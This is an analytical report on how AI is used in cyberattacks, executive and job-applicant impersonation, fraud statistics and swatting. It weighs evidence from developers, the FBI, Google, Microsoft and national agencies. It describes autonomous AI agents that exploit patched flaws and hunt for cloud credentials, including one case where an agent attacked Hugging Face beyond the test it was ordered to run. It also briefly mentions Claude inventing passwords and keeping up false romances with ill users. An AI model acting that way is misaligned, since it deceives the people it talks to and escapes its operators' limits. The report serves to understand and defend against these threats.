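Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse", because it picked the most notable and novel ones. Several highly autonomous operations in one report don't show that such operations are common. The 832 accounts are a better guide to ordinary offenders, and most of those accounts used Claude to prepare tools.

All of these people also got caught. An agent that attacks dozens of organisations sends a huge number of requests, so a developer has far more chances to notice it than to notice someone who asks for help with one phishing email. This probably makes autonomous attacks look like a larger share of misuse than they are. But a skilled group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers never appears in a developer's logs. The most capable offenders may therefore be missing too, and developers can't tell from their logs which kind of misuse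 they miss more of.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that people used its models to identify scams about three times as often as to create them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). This ratio doesn't measure harm, because one fraudster's message can go to thousands of people, while someone checking a suspicious text usually protects only themselves.

The developers also have their own interests. Catching a state-backed group makes a company look vigilant, and saying that its model did the work of ten hackers makes the product look powerful. Claims that do both, such as the 80 to 90 per cent estimate, need the most outside evidence. Admissions that embarrass the company deserve more trust. Anthropic, for example, had little to gain by reporting that Claude invented passwords or kept up a false romance with people who said they were seriously ill.

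Anthropic also says that none of the hacking, scam or fraud cases in its September report involved its more capable Fable or Mythos models, and it credits their stronger safeguards. That account reflects well on the company, and outsiders cannot check it. The safeguards may have worked, but offenders may also have stayed with cheaper models that were good enough, or misused the newer ones without getting caught.

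## What investigators, victims and governments report about AI-run intrusions

Hackers leave traces on the systems they attack, even when no AI developer can see what they are doing. Victims, security companies and government agencies can often use these traces to establish what an intruder took, but they usually have to infer that an AI played a part.

### Signs that an AI took part

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned American organisations about attacks by AI agents. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists typical signs of an agent: faster decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered passwords. "Super intelligence" here means AI. The FBI uses the term because of an executive order, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

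Adapting to failure is better evidence of an AI agent than speed, because ordinary scanning programs are also fast. A simple scanner works through a fixed list, whereas an agent reads the error message and tries something else. A skilled person can do that too, but rarely within seconds.

The best evidence comes from the attackers' own computers. Attackers sometimes leave a server open to the internet, and investigators who find it may recover instructions for AI agents, records of what the agents did, and stolen files.

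| Sign | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| High speed, many actions at once | The attack was automated | An ordinary script |
| Quick changes after each failure | An agent was reading the results | A skilled person with prepared tools |
| Code or comments in a language model's style | A model helped write the code | People may have run the attack itself |
| An AI tool's name in network traffic | The attacker used that tool | A false label, or an authorised security test |
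| An AI tool's control page on the attacker's server | The attacker had the tool running | A person may still have done much of the work |
| Agent instructions and activity records on the attacker's server | What the agents were for, and often what they did | Very little, if the records match the victim's |

The FBI warns that attackers can change or fake the labels in their traffic, and that some add reassuring words such as "authorized". Internet addresses can also be misleading, because a cloud company may later give an address an attacker used to a harmless customer.

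How much a sign should change an investigator's mind depends on how much more common it is in AI-run intrusions than in others:

odds of AI after the sign = odds before × (share of AI-run intrusions with the sign ÷ share of other intrusions with it)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 per cent of intrusions are AI-run. If 90 per cent of AI-run intrusions are very fast, but so are 30 per cent of the others, speed raises the probability that an intrusion is AI-run from 20 to 43 per cent. If investigators recover agent instructions in 40 per cent of AI-run intrusions and 1 per cent of the others, finding them raises the probability from 20 to 91 per cent. Counting high speed and simultaneous activity as two separate signs would overstate the evidence, because most automated attacks show both.

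### Google's unattended attack system

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, claims to have found the first attack without human involvement. The claim relies heavily on recovered files. According to Otto, hackers had set up several agents to watch for security updates to widely used software. When a fix came out, the agents compared the code before and after, inferred the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. They used both leading models and locally hosted ones, so no single developer's logs would have shown the whole operation.

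Victim data on the hackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The code comments were in Russian, so Google described the hackers as Russian-speaking, but it did not name a group or state. That caution makes sense because anyone can ask a model to write comments in Russian.

The files are good evidence that the system could find and exploit flaws unattended, but weaker evidence about what happened at each website. Otto gives no number of successful break-ins. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, more cautiously writes that traces suggested French targets and that human intervention was limited. A person who watched from another computer, ready to stop the system, might have left no trace on the server.

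### Which attack was first

Whether this was the "first fully automated" attack depends on which human contributions count. Every candidate involved people somewhere:

| Case | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign, 2025 | Most of the tactical work | Chose targets and approved the main steps |
| Mass password theft, spring 2026 | Planned, built and ran the theft in under six hours | Supplied the instructions, and perhaps made the initial break-in |
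| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Chose the victim and broke in | Ordered a hacking test, but not this attack |
| French websites, reported November 2026 | Found flaws, wrote exploits and ran them | Built the system and supplied access to models |

News outlets disagree about who made the initial break-in in the spring case, which Google's investigators also uncovered. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that AI agents broke into the cloud system where the theft began. CyberInsider writes that the attacker broke in and then combined a programming chatbot with prepared agent instructions. If a person made the initial break-in, most of the attack was automated, but not all of it.

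Google's claim is reasonable if a fully automated attack is one that a person deliberately starts and in which no person helps find the flaw or break in. The Hugging Face agents' attack meets only the second condition, because no one deliberately started it. If building the system counts as taking part, no attack has been fully automated.

The most important change for victims is that nobody has to approve each break-in, because the hackers' working hours then no longer limit the number of targets. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, as recently as April, Google had not widely seen fully agentic attacks on a mass scale.

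### Switzerland's changing count

On 24 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the country's first confirmed attacks with AI agents. Its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* describes agents that exploit known flaws and easily guessed passwords, often in a fraction of the time a person would need. The agency later revised its figures twice.

| Date | Attacks | Successful |
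|---|---|---|
| 24 November | Number not given | All |
| 26 November | 5 | 4 |
| 2 December | 10 | 3 |

*Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), from the trade outlet The Hacker News, reports five AI-assisted attacks. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

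Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reports the later figures, which the agency gave to the broadcaster SRF. Six attacks targeted cantonal authorities, and one succeeded. Attacks on an IT service provider and an educational institution also succeeded, but those on two financial companies failed.

The number of successes fell from four to three, which could not happen if the agency was only adding new cases to the same list. It may have reclassified a case or counted a different group of victims. The success rate may have fallen from 80 to 30 per cent because organisations that have lost data are likely to come forward first, while those that blocked an attack may not think to report it until they hear that others were hit. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often such agents succeed.

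The University of Lugano disclosed a breach in which attackers took data on about 8,000 users in mid-November. Its operations director, Alan Valnegri, told SRF that an automated agent had apparently searched the network and exploited a flaw in software for making forms. He cited system logs showing that the intruder had opened all the files at the same time. That is good evidence of automation, but an ordinary script could do it too, so the logs he described don't prove that a language model chose the steps. Valnegri thought identity theft was now the greatest danger, because criminals could use the data to apply to banks, insurers or authorities in the victims' names.

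### An internet provider and an AI company

On 1 December, Microsoft published a more detailed case in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), which describes an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider. About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, the intruder was searching subscriber records containing names, addresses and phone numbers. Within 13 minutes, the intruder had planted malicious programs on three more servers, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

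When logins failed, the intruder changed accounts and settings, and when it could not connect directly to an outside computer, it set up another route within minutes. It collected data and spread to other servers at the same time. A small, well-prepared team might have managed this, but Microsoft also found that the hacked machines had been communicating with an address that hosted the control page of an AI hacking tool.

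This evidence links the intrusion to a working copy of the tool. It does not show, in Microsoft's words, "how work was divided between the operator and AI capabilities". The intrusion could therefore have been semi-autonomous or close to autonomous, and ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) notes that Microsoft did not go as far as calling it fully autonomous. Microsoft saw the same habits in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator, a retailer and two universities.

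A failed attack on the AI company Perplexity provided better evidence of autonomy. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that an agent spent two weeks in late October and early November trying to get into the company's systems. It used more than 40 disposable accounts and once sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity says the agent reached no internal services, private customer data or platform secrets.

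An ordinary program could also have produced those request rates. The stronger evidence came from an exposed server, where investigators found more than 10,000 files from the campaign. The files showed an agent working almost entirely by itself, with the single goal of obtaining login details that would let it run two of the newest AI models through somebody else's cloud account. Related attacks did obtain cloud login details at two other companies, which Perplexity did not name.

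Perplexity credits its own agent product with first noticing the attack, on 2 November, five to nine days after the attacker created the first accounts. The company has a commercial reason to say so. The attack also shows that persistence doesn't guarantee success. The attacker's agent tried many variations on one method of reaching internal systems, and each failed because Perplexity checked the destination at the moment of connection.

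### Warnings from governments

The FBI's December warning covers far more victims in much less detail. It describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement agencies. The FBI did not name or count the victims, and it announced no arrests. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). CISA did not separate failed attempts from break-ins.

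The Hacker News also reports that people still chose the targets and oversaw the agents in the campaigns documented so far. This is hard to reconcile with Google's account of an attack that involved no person at any stage. Both accounts can be true if Google's case is an exception, or if "oversaw" includes starting a system and checking on it later.

Two campaigns in October give a better idea of scale. Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state used agents to try to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike, a security company, linked another China-based group to attacks on more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries. The attackers planted malware at nine of them, or fewer than 5 per cent. That success rate might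 lead a person trying 200 targets by hand to give up, but an agent can try them in parallel.

Indian authorities have reported direct financial losses. In attacks on banks and payment companies, the intruders altered business records or approvals so that the victims' normal payment systems sent the money. India's computer emergency response team did not disclose the amount stolen. It reported that in one campaign, AI agents had cut the time between entry and final damage from days to a few hours, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

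### Counting the reports

Government warnings rarely include numbers that can be added up. To help fill this gap, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list, compiles published cases in which attackers used AI or credibly may have used it. By 17 November it had 289 entries.

| Year | Reported incidents | AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

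AI only assisted a person in 197 of the 289 incidents, the attack was semi-autonomous in 67, and the AI ran by itself in 25. Google announced its "first" only a day before this count, so the count must use a looser definition of autonomy than Google's.

The compilers grade 146 cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. A case is confirmed if a single source (the model's developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator) states that AI was used and has evidence such as logs or recovered prompts. Only 57 cases, about a fifth, had reports from two or more independent publishers. Another 201 had reports from one, and 31 were known only through an incident database. A case can therefore count as confirmed even if no outsider has checked it, as with many cases that developers report from their own logs.

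The yearly totals include voice-clone and fake-video fraud as well as network intrusions. Each operation is one entry, so a campaign against 200 organisations counts the same as one failed phone call to a company. If operations are getting larger, the totals could understate the growth in harm.

It could also overstate the growth in attacks, because an attack gets onto the list only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and publishes an account:

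reports = attacks × share noticed, linked to AI and published

Suppose there were 1,000 AI-related attacks in 2025 and 8 per cent led to a published report, giving the 80 entries on the list for that year. The 177 entries for 2026 could come from 2,212 attacks at the same rate, from 1,475 attacks if the rate rose to 12 per cent, or from the same 1,000 attacks if it rose to 17.7 per cent. The list alone is not enough to tell which is closest to the truth.

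The reporting rate probably did rise. Agencies have published signs to look for, so a company may now match an intrusion to a known AI tool when it would once have recorded ordinary scanning. Journalists are also more interested in the subject. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that one can now assume all attackers use AI in some capacity. If he is right, nearly every new attack could qualify as AI-assisted, and the number of entries would depend mainly on how many investigators mention it.

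The change in the mix is harder to attribute to reporting. AI did attack work in 16 per cent of the 2025 cases and 45 per cent of the 2026 cases. If the real mix had stayed the same, such cases would have had to become about four times as likely to reach the list, relative to cases where AI only assisted. Attacks by agents are more newsworthy than well-written phishing emails, but probably not by enough to account for the change.

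Several governments also report an increase from their own casework. Britain's agency has seen a "marked rise" since September, and Italy's response team has watched AI agents break into large numbers of systems within hours, The Hacker News reports. These agencies share information and read one another's warnings, so their accounts are not fully independent. Together, the accounts still make a real increase likely, but its size is not yet known.

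Counts of hacking tools are a poor substitute for counts of AI-run intrusions, because security teams run these tools too and one attacker may run several copies. The Swiss NCSC found that the number of AI hacking agents reachable online had almost doubled since October. Another count listed 8,427 control pages for a single tool, 7,596 of which first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub removed the original.

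### Old weaknesses, exploited faster

Sceptics can accept that attacks have increased and still doubt that AI has changed much. A blog post by Britain's NCSC on 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, supports their doubt. The agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It added that AI tools give a typical attacker no new capability.

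Figures from before the recent wave show the same weaknesses. In the second half of 2025, flaws in other companies' software accounted for 44.5 per cent of the initial break-ins that Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* analysed, and weak or missing passwords for 27.2 per cent. Most of the software flaws were already known. The figures cover only some of the activity on Google's cloud, and they can vary widely. In the first half of the year, software flaws accounted for 2.9 per cent. But installing updates and using strong passwords would have closed the most common ways in, whether or not the attackers used AI.

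Even a known flaw becomes much more dangerous when attackers can exploit it sooner. Suppose 1,000 organisations install an update at an even rate over 30 days. If attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, 333 organisations are still exposed when it is ready. If they need one day, 967 are. The attack system that Google found was built to target organisations that have not yet installed an update, and the Swiss NCSC now advises installing critical updates for internet-facing systems within 24 hours.

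Cheap agents also make more organisations worth attacking, as Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018. This is consistent with the British agency's view that AI brings greater speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. The disagreement is mostly about whether a large enough change in speed and scale counts as a new threat, and it probably does for a small company that attackers used to overlook.

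Attackers may also be finding more previously unknown flaws. According to Otto, Google counted 22 such flaws in use by attackers in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If discoveries were independent and averaged 11 per month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. However, discoveries are not independent, since one group may use several flaws in the same campaign, and August may have drawn attention because it was unusual.

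The count also doesn't show who or what found the flaws. AI may have helped attackers find more of them, but it may also have helped defenders notice more attacks that were already happening. Google's November attack system cannot account for much of the rise, because it worked from published fixes, and a flaw with a published fix is no longer unknown. A large number of AI-written exploits also doesn't necessarily mean more successful attacks. After the makers of a common programming language fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work.

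In May, Google announced the first case in which an attacker had a zero-day exploit (one for a previously unknown flaw) that Google "believe[s] was developed with AI". The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that. The finding comes from a Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) report that drew on incident investigations, activity on Google's Gemini models and other research. Google is right to word the claim carefully, because an exploit can show signs that a model wrote the code without revealing whether the model or a person discovered the flaw.

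## Impersonation: case reports and complaint statistics

Less is publicly known about AI's part in impersonation than in hacking, because network intruders usually leave files and logs, while a phone call from someone posing as a chief executive may leave only the victim's memory of it. In the best-known cases, a voice or video generator copied a real person, and human offenders seem to have done most of the other work. No public record shows an AI agent running any of these operations.

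### Executives

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. It invited the employee to a video conference about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee had doubts but made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). The fraud came to light about a week after the first contact, when the employee checked with head office.

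Police said that everyone else in the meeting was fake, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a June 2024 reply to a legislator, explains that the fraudsters had made the video in advance from footage and recordings they found online, so the employee did not have a conversation with them in the meeting. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. Police were still investigating then.

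So a video and voice generator produced the meeting. The police account does not say whether a language model wrote the email or the messages, and a person could easily have written both. The same approach worked on another company that May, when a staff member attended a fake conference of nearly 30 minutes and transferred almost HK$4 million.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an indictment on 5 November in the year's best-documented case. Prosecutors accuse three men of taking about $129 million from companies around the world, but no court has yet tested the allegations. Police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in the UK, and the United States is seeking their extradition.

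The scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). Someone posing as the chief executive would ask an employee for help with a confidential deal, and on calls the group used AI to mimic the executive's voice or image. The employee was then told to contact a second impostor, posing as a lawyer at a large international firm, who gave the payment instructions. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reported that one defendant, Jacob Soall, allegedly played many of the British lawyers and worked from a handwritten script. The announcement does not name the tools or say whether a person spoke through voice-changing software or a model produced the words as well.

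The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies. Prosecutors list six losses, which average $5.3 million. At that average, total losses of $129 million would mean about 24 victims, or roughly 1 per cent of 2,000 targets. The real number is probably higher, because prosecutors tend to list large losses, but most targets evidently did not pay.

### Officials

In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had contacted senators, governors and business executives. Some received calls in a voice that sounded like hers, and officials suspected the impostor had used AI. Wiles told associates that someone had got into the contacts on her personal phone, so the list of people to call may have come from a hack. The public reports do not establish how the impostor made the voice or who wrote the impostor's text messages.

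The next month an impostor posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal. KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* reports that the impostor left voicemails for at least two of them, according to a State Department cable. The cable suggested the aim was to get information or access to accounts. An official told the Associated Press the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

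An impersonator who uses a voicemail or robocall doesn't have to answer questions, as in Arup's fake meeting. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a robocall that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to tell them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. People chose the message and the recipients, and used AI only to produce the voice.

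The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone networks, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for disguising the number the calls came from, which would have been illegal with a human voice too. A phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted arranging the calls but said they were meant as a warning about AI. The defence argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not recognised it.

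### Job applicants

North Korea sends IT workers to look for remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, mainly to earn money for the state. KnowBe4, an American security training company, said in July 2024 that it had hired one as a software engineer. The applicant used a real American's stolen identity, passed a background check and attended four video interviews. The photo on file was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 discovered the deception when the new employee's laptop began loading malicious software, and said it lost no data.

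In this case, an image generator helped with one document, and a real person apparently sat through the interviews. KnowBe4's account does not show whether a language model helped with the application or the answers. Anthropic's logs show that other North Korean workers relied on Claude for much of their daily programming.

Court cases provide little evidence about the use of AI, because prosecutors can prove fraud without showing that AI was used. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 companies. The scheme brought in over $17 million, and the case depended on stolen identities and on company laptops she kept at home.

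The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes interviews in which an applicant's lip movements did not match the voice. It says the goal generally appears to be access to private computer networks, which is why the direct losses look small.

Fake employers also deceive job seekers. AARP's *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?* describes a 65-year-old American who applied for a $300,000 job and was interviewed first by text and then for 30 minutes by phone, both times by what seemed to be a bot. If the applicant was right, a language model conducted both interviews. But the only evidence is the applicant's impression, and in listening experiments people were poor at telling AI voices from human ones.

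### What the complaint figures count

The FBI's complaint centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time, it also counted complaints that contained "AI-related information". There were 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of fraud | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI-related share of complaints | AI-related share of losses |
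|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and false trust | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| All complaints, including other types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money, is the category closest to the Arup case. AI appears in only about one in 180 of these complaints. Investment fraud accounts for 71 per cent of the AI-related losses. The "AI-related" label is also loose, since it could cover a scam that merely advertised an AI trading tool.

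Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which scammers use cloned voices to pose as relatives in trouble. That is a small sum given how much attention these scams get.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, received more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion. Its headline figures do not separate scams that used AI from those that did not.

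Hong Kong's police have kept separate figures for deepfake fraud since 2023. They recorded only three cases from January to November 2024, according to the Hong Kong government's *Regulation of productions involving artificial intelligence technologies*, in a year with about 44,500 frauds of all kinds. These few cases involved large losses. Online fraud reports rose by less than 1 per cent in the first five months of 2024, the South China Morning Post reported, and a police insider attributed part of the rise in losses to the Arup case and the similar one in May. Hong Kong's largest fraud in the first nine months of 2025, worth HK$145 million, used a deepfake of someone the victim knew, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*.

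### Why victims seldom know

In December 2025 Jake Becchina, a spokesperson for the Kansas City police, said that any of the scams reported there could be using AI, but that no victim had reported knowing that a voice was AI-generated. His comments appear in Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police*, a story about a fake hostage call.

Most victims hear the voice once, under stress, and have no recording to check afterwards. They are even less likely to notice that a language model researched them or wrote an email, because the email looks like any other. Companies can hire investigators, which many individuals can't do, and a company that has lost more has more reason to find out how it happened. This may partly explain why AI-related business email compromise complaints had an average loss of about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all such complaints.

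The New York indictment suggests that the FBI's count may miss much AI-related fraud. Spread evenly over the scheme's 20 months, the alleged losses of $129 million would come to about $77 million in 2025. The FBI counted only $30 million in losses from AI-related business email compromise that year. Some victims were outside the United States and the losses were probably uneven, which could explain part of the gap, but many victims may also have reported the fraud without mentioning AI.

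Victims can make the opposite mistake too. In one of the listening studies, people took two different real speakers for the same person about a quarter of the time. A parent who believed an ordinary actor was their child might later conclude that the caller must have used a clone. If s is the true share of scams that use AI, r the share of those victims who recognise it, and f the share of other victims who wrongly blame AI, then

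reported share = s × r + (1 − s) × f

Suppose that 5 per cent of complaints about scams that used AI mention it (r), as do 1 per cent of complaints about scams that didn't (f). If 2 per cent of scams use AI, 1.1 per cent of all complaints will mention it. If 20 per cent do, 1.8 per cent will. These rates are invented, but they show that it is hard to tell rare use of AI from common use by counting complaints that mention it.

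### Is AI driving the growth?

AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that Microsoft researchers analysed 531,000 fraud reports made to AARP's helpline and the Better Business Bureau. Reports of scams that victims identified as AI-enabled increased 20-fold from 2023 to 2025. People also became much more aware of AI in those years, which may account for part of the increase. For example, reports would grow 20-fold if actual use grew fivefold and victims became four times as likely to recognise or suspect it.

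AI probably has some real effect on fraud, because it reduces the labour required. The FBI says investment scammers use it to generate thousands of conversations quickly, and Anthropic's logs show paid dating apps doing something similar with fake partners.

Recorded AI-related losses are too small to explain most of the growth in losses reported to the FBI, which rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if all $893 million of the AI-related losses depended on AI, and there were none the year before, they would account for only 21 per cent of the increase. Losses in which the use of AI went unrecognised could raise that share, but nobody has measured by how much.

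According to the FTC, losses to impostor scams rose by nearly 20 per cent in 2025, while losses to all fraud rose by about 25 per cent. Impostor scams were also the most reported type of fraud for the ninth year in a row, a run that began long before good voice clones were cheap. This is evidence against AI helping impostors more than other fraudsters, though it could be helping both equally.

Some of the rise has more ordinary causes. Reports of government impostors rose by 40 per cent, which the FTC attributes partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls. Losses to them rose by only about 6 per cent, from $866 million to $920 million (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2026). The average loss per report therefore fell by about a quarter, which is consistent with many more people receiving cheap mass texts. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC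 says* reported that an FTC official linked the rise in total fraud losses to a sharp increase in people who lost $100,000 or more. The FTC's *Data Spotlight* (2026) found that reported losses to scams on social media were eight times higher than in 2020. AI may have contributed to either trend, but so could better access to victims and easier ways to move large sums.

A clearer example is Hong Kong, where telephone scams nearly tripled from 3,213 cases in 2023 to 9,204 in 2024, according to government figures. The Hong Kong Police's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* describes a tactic that first appeared in 2024, in which callers pose as customer service staff. It accounted for 5,575 cases that year, equal to 93 per cent of the increase. The tactic doesn't require voice cloning, because a caller who claims to be an unfamiliar employee doesn't need to sound like anyone in particular.

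In 2025 Hong Kong's total fraud losses fell by 11.3 per cent, to about HK$8.1 billion, even as voice generators kept improving. Police credit nearly half of the fall to a programme in which officers look for suspicious payment patterns and contact people before they send more money. But the number of elderly victims rose in several types of fraud. Cases of "Guess Who" scams against the elderly, in which a caller poses as someone the victim knows, rose by 58 per cent. Voice cloning could be part of the reason, but the scam predates it. Traditionally, the caller asks the victim to guess who is speaking and then claims to be whoever the victim names.

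## False emergency reports: court records, police notices and press investigations

A swatter is usually an impersonator too, posing as a gunman, a hostage-taker or a witness. A company can tell its staff to turn away suspicious callers, but an emergency call taker who does that may leave someone to die, and swatters exploit this. By 2022 some were using computer-generated voices, though it is much less clear how many of those voices came from AI.

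### Swatting before AI

The US emergency number, 911, received about 600,000 calls a day when Bookman (2013) reported on swatting for the broadcaster NPR. Trey Forgety of the National Emergency Number Association said that call takers start by treating every call "as if it is a legitimate call for help". The volume makes screening difficult. A check that wrongly flagged one genuine call in a thousand would flag about 600 a day, and some of those callers would be in danger.

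In 2017 police in Wichita, Kansas, shot dead a 28-year-old man after a false report of a hostage situation. The caller made the report because of a dispute over a video game and had never met the man, according to Baker in *Swatting and False Emergency Calls*. By 2024 swatting had caused at least two deaths, one from police gunfire and one from a heart attack, according to The Week (2024). Many other people had suffered injuries or lasting trauma.

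NPR's *Those fake active shooter calls to schools?* counted 182 schools in 28 US states that received false calls about threats between 13 September and 21 October 2022, or nearly five schools a day. In Chillicothe, Ohio, police heard that a gunman had injured 24 students at the high school. Officers ran through the hallways, some with rifles and pistols drawn, and found no attacker.

NPR also obtained the call log of a phone number used for false bomb reports that spring. On 21 April the caller contacted 80 places in three states. The voice and story closely resembled those in several of the autumn recordings, so one person or group may have been behind many of the calls. Internet records pointed to Ethiopia, but investigators could not be sure who or where the caller was. The caller sounded like a grown man with an accent, and NPR reported no sign of a synthetic voice. If the voice was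 human, one person contacted 80 places in a day without AI.

### A swatting service with computer-made voices

The best-documented case of synthetic voices in swatting is that of Torswats, a swatter who made false threats for money. Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, reported on Torswats in April 2023. Torswats advertised closing a school for $75 and having police handcuff someone and search their house for $50, with discounts for returning customers.

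Torswats had posted at least 35 recordings of the calls online. Motherboard's reporters listened to them and judged that all but two used a synthetic voice, usually male. They matched several recordings to local news reports of lockdowns and searches. None of those reports had mentioned Torswats or a synthetic voice.

One of these calls, in February 2023, falsely reported explosives at a high school in Dubuque, Iowa. The school went into lockdown while police searched it and found nothing. Brendan Welsh, a Dubuque police spokesman, confirmed to Motherboard that the calls used "an automated or synthesized voice". Authorities charged a 16-year-old boy, who had allegedly ordered the threats, with making a threat of terrorism. Welsh said investigators believed the boy had worked with someone outside the area.

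After the article appeared, Torswats deleted the recordings and announced a break of at least a month. The later court case showed that Torswats was making threats again in May.

Torswats was Alan Filion, a teenager in Lancaster, California. A private investigator, Brad Dennis, helped the authorities solve the case, according to Newser's *Inside the Hunt for a Notorious Swatter*, which summarises a Wired investigation. The Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion*, lists "Torswats" among Filion's aliases, which connects him to the recordings that Motherboard heard.

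Police arrested Filion on 18 January 2024 over a threat to a religious institution in Sanford, Florida. The arrest affidavit also alleged that Filion had threatened an FBI facility in West Virginia that houses a database for tracking swatting, according to Campus Safety's *Teen Charged in Florida Mosque Swatting*. Someone then made a false bomb report about the FBI facility, and swatting calls targeted the homes of several senior FBI officials over the following days.

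In November 2024 Filion pleaded guilty to four counts of making interstate threats to injure another person. The plea agreement covers more than 375 swatting and threat calls between about August 2022 and January 2024. Filion made most of them at age 16, according to the Department of Justice's *California Teenager Pleads Guilty in Florida to Making Hundreds of ‘Swatting’ Calls*. The four counts covered the Sanford threat, calls about a high school in Washington State and a historically Black college or university in Florida, and a call to a Texas police department. In the Texas call Filion impersonated a real senior federal law enforcement officer and gave that officer's home address.

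In some cases officers entered homes with their weapons drawn and detained the people inside. Filion's calls also kept dispatchers and the officers they sent from responding to other emergencies. He made the calls "for both profit and recreation", according to the Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*.

On 11 February 2025 a federal judge sentenced Filion to four years in prison and three years of supervised release. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Filion* (2025) explains to victims that prosecutors could not charge every call because there were so many.

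### What the voice contributed

Nobody has publicly identified the software that produced Torswats' voices. Motherboard could not tell whether it was an AI tool or some other speech synthesiser. Programs that read typed text aloud are decades old, and one of those could have produced the voices. *Incident 524* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI, lists "deepfake technology" among the systems allegedly involved. But it also states that the exact tool is unknown, and its only source is the Motherboard article, so it adds no separate evidence that the voices came from AI.

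The voice answered dispatchers' questions with little delay, and Motherboard concluded that Torswats could change its words during a call. This suggests that a person chose the words and software spoke them, which would make the operation assisted at most. Filion wrote in January 2023 that he had turned swatting into a business six to nine months earlier, between about April and July 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a language model is unlikely to have written the earliest calls.

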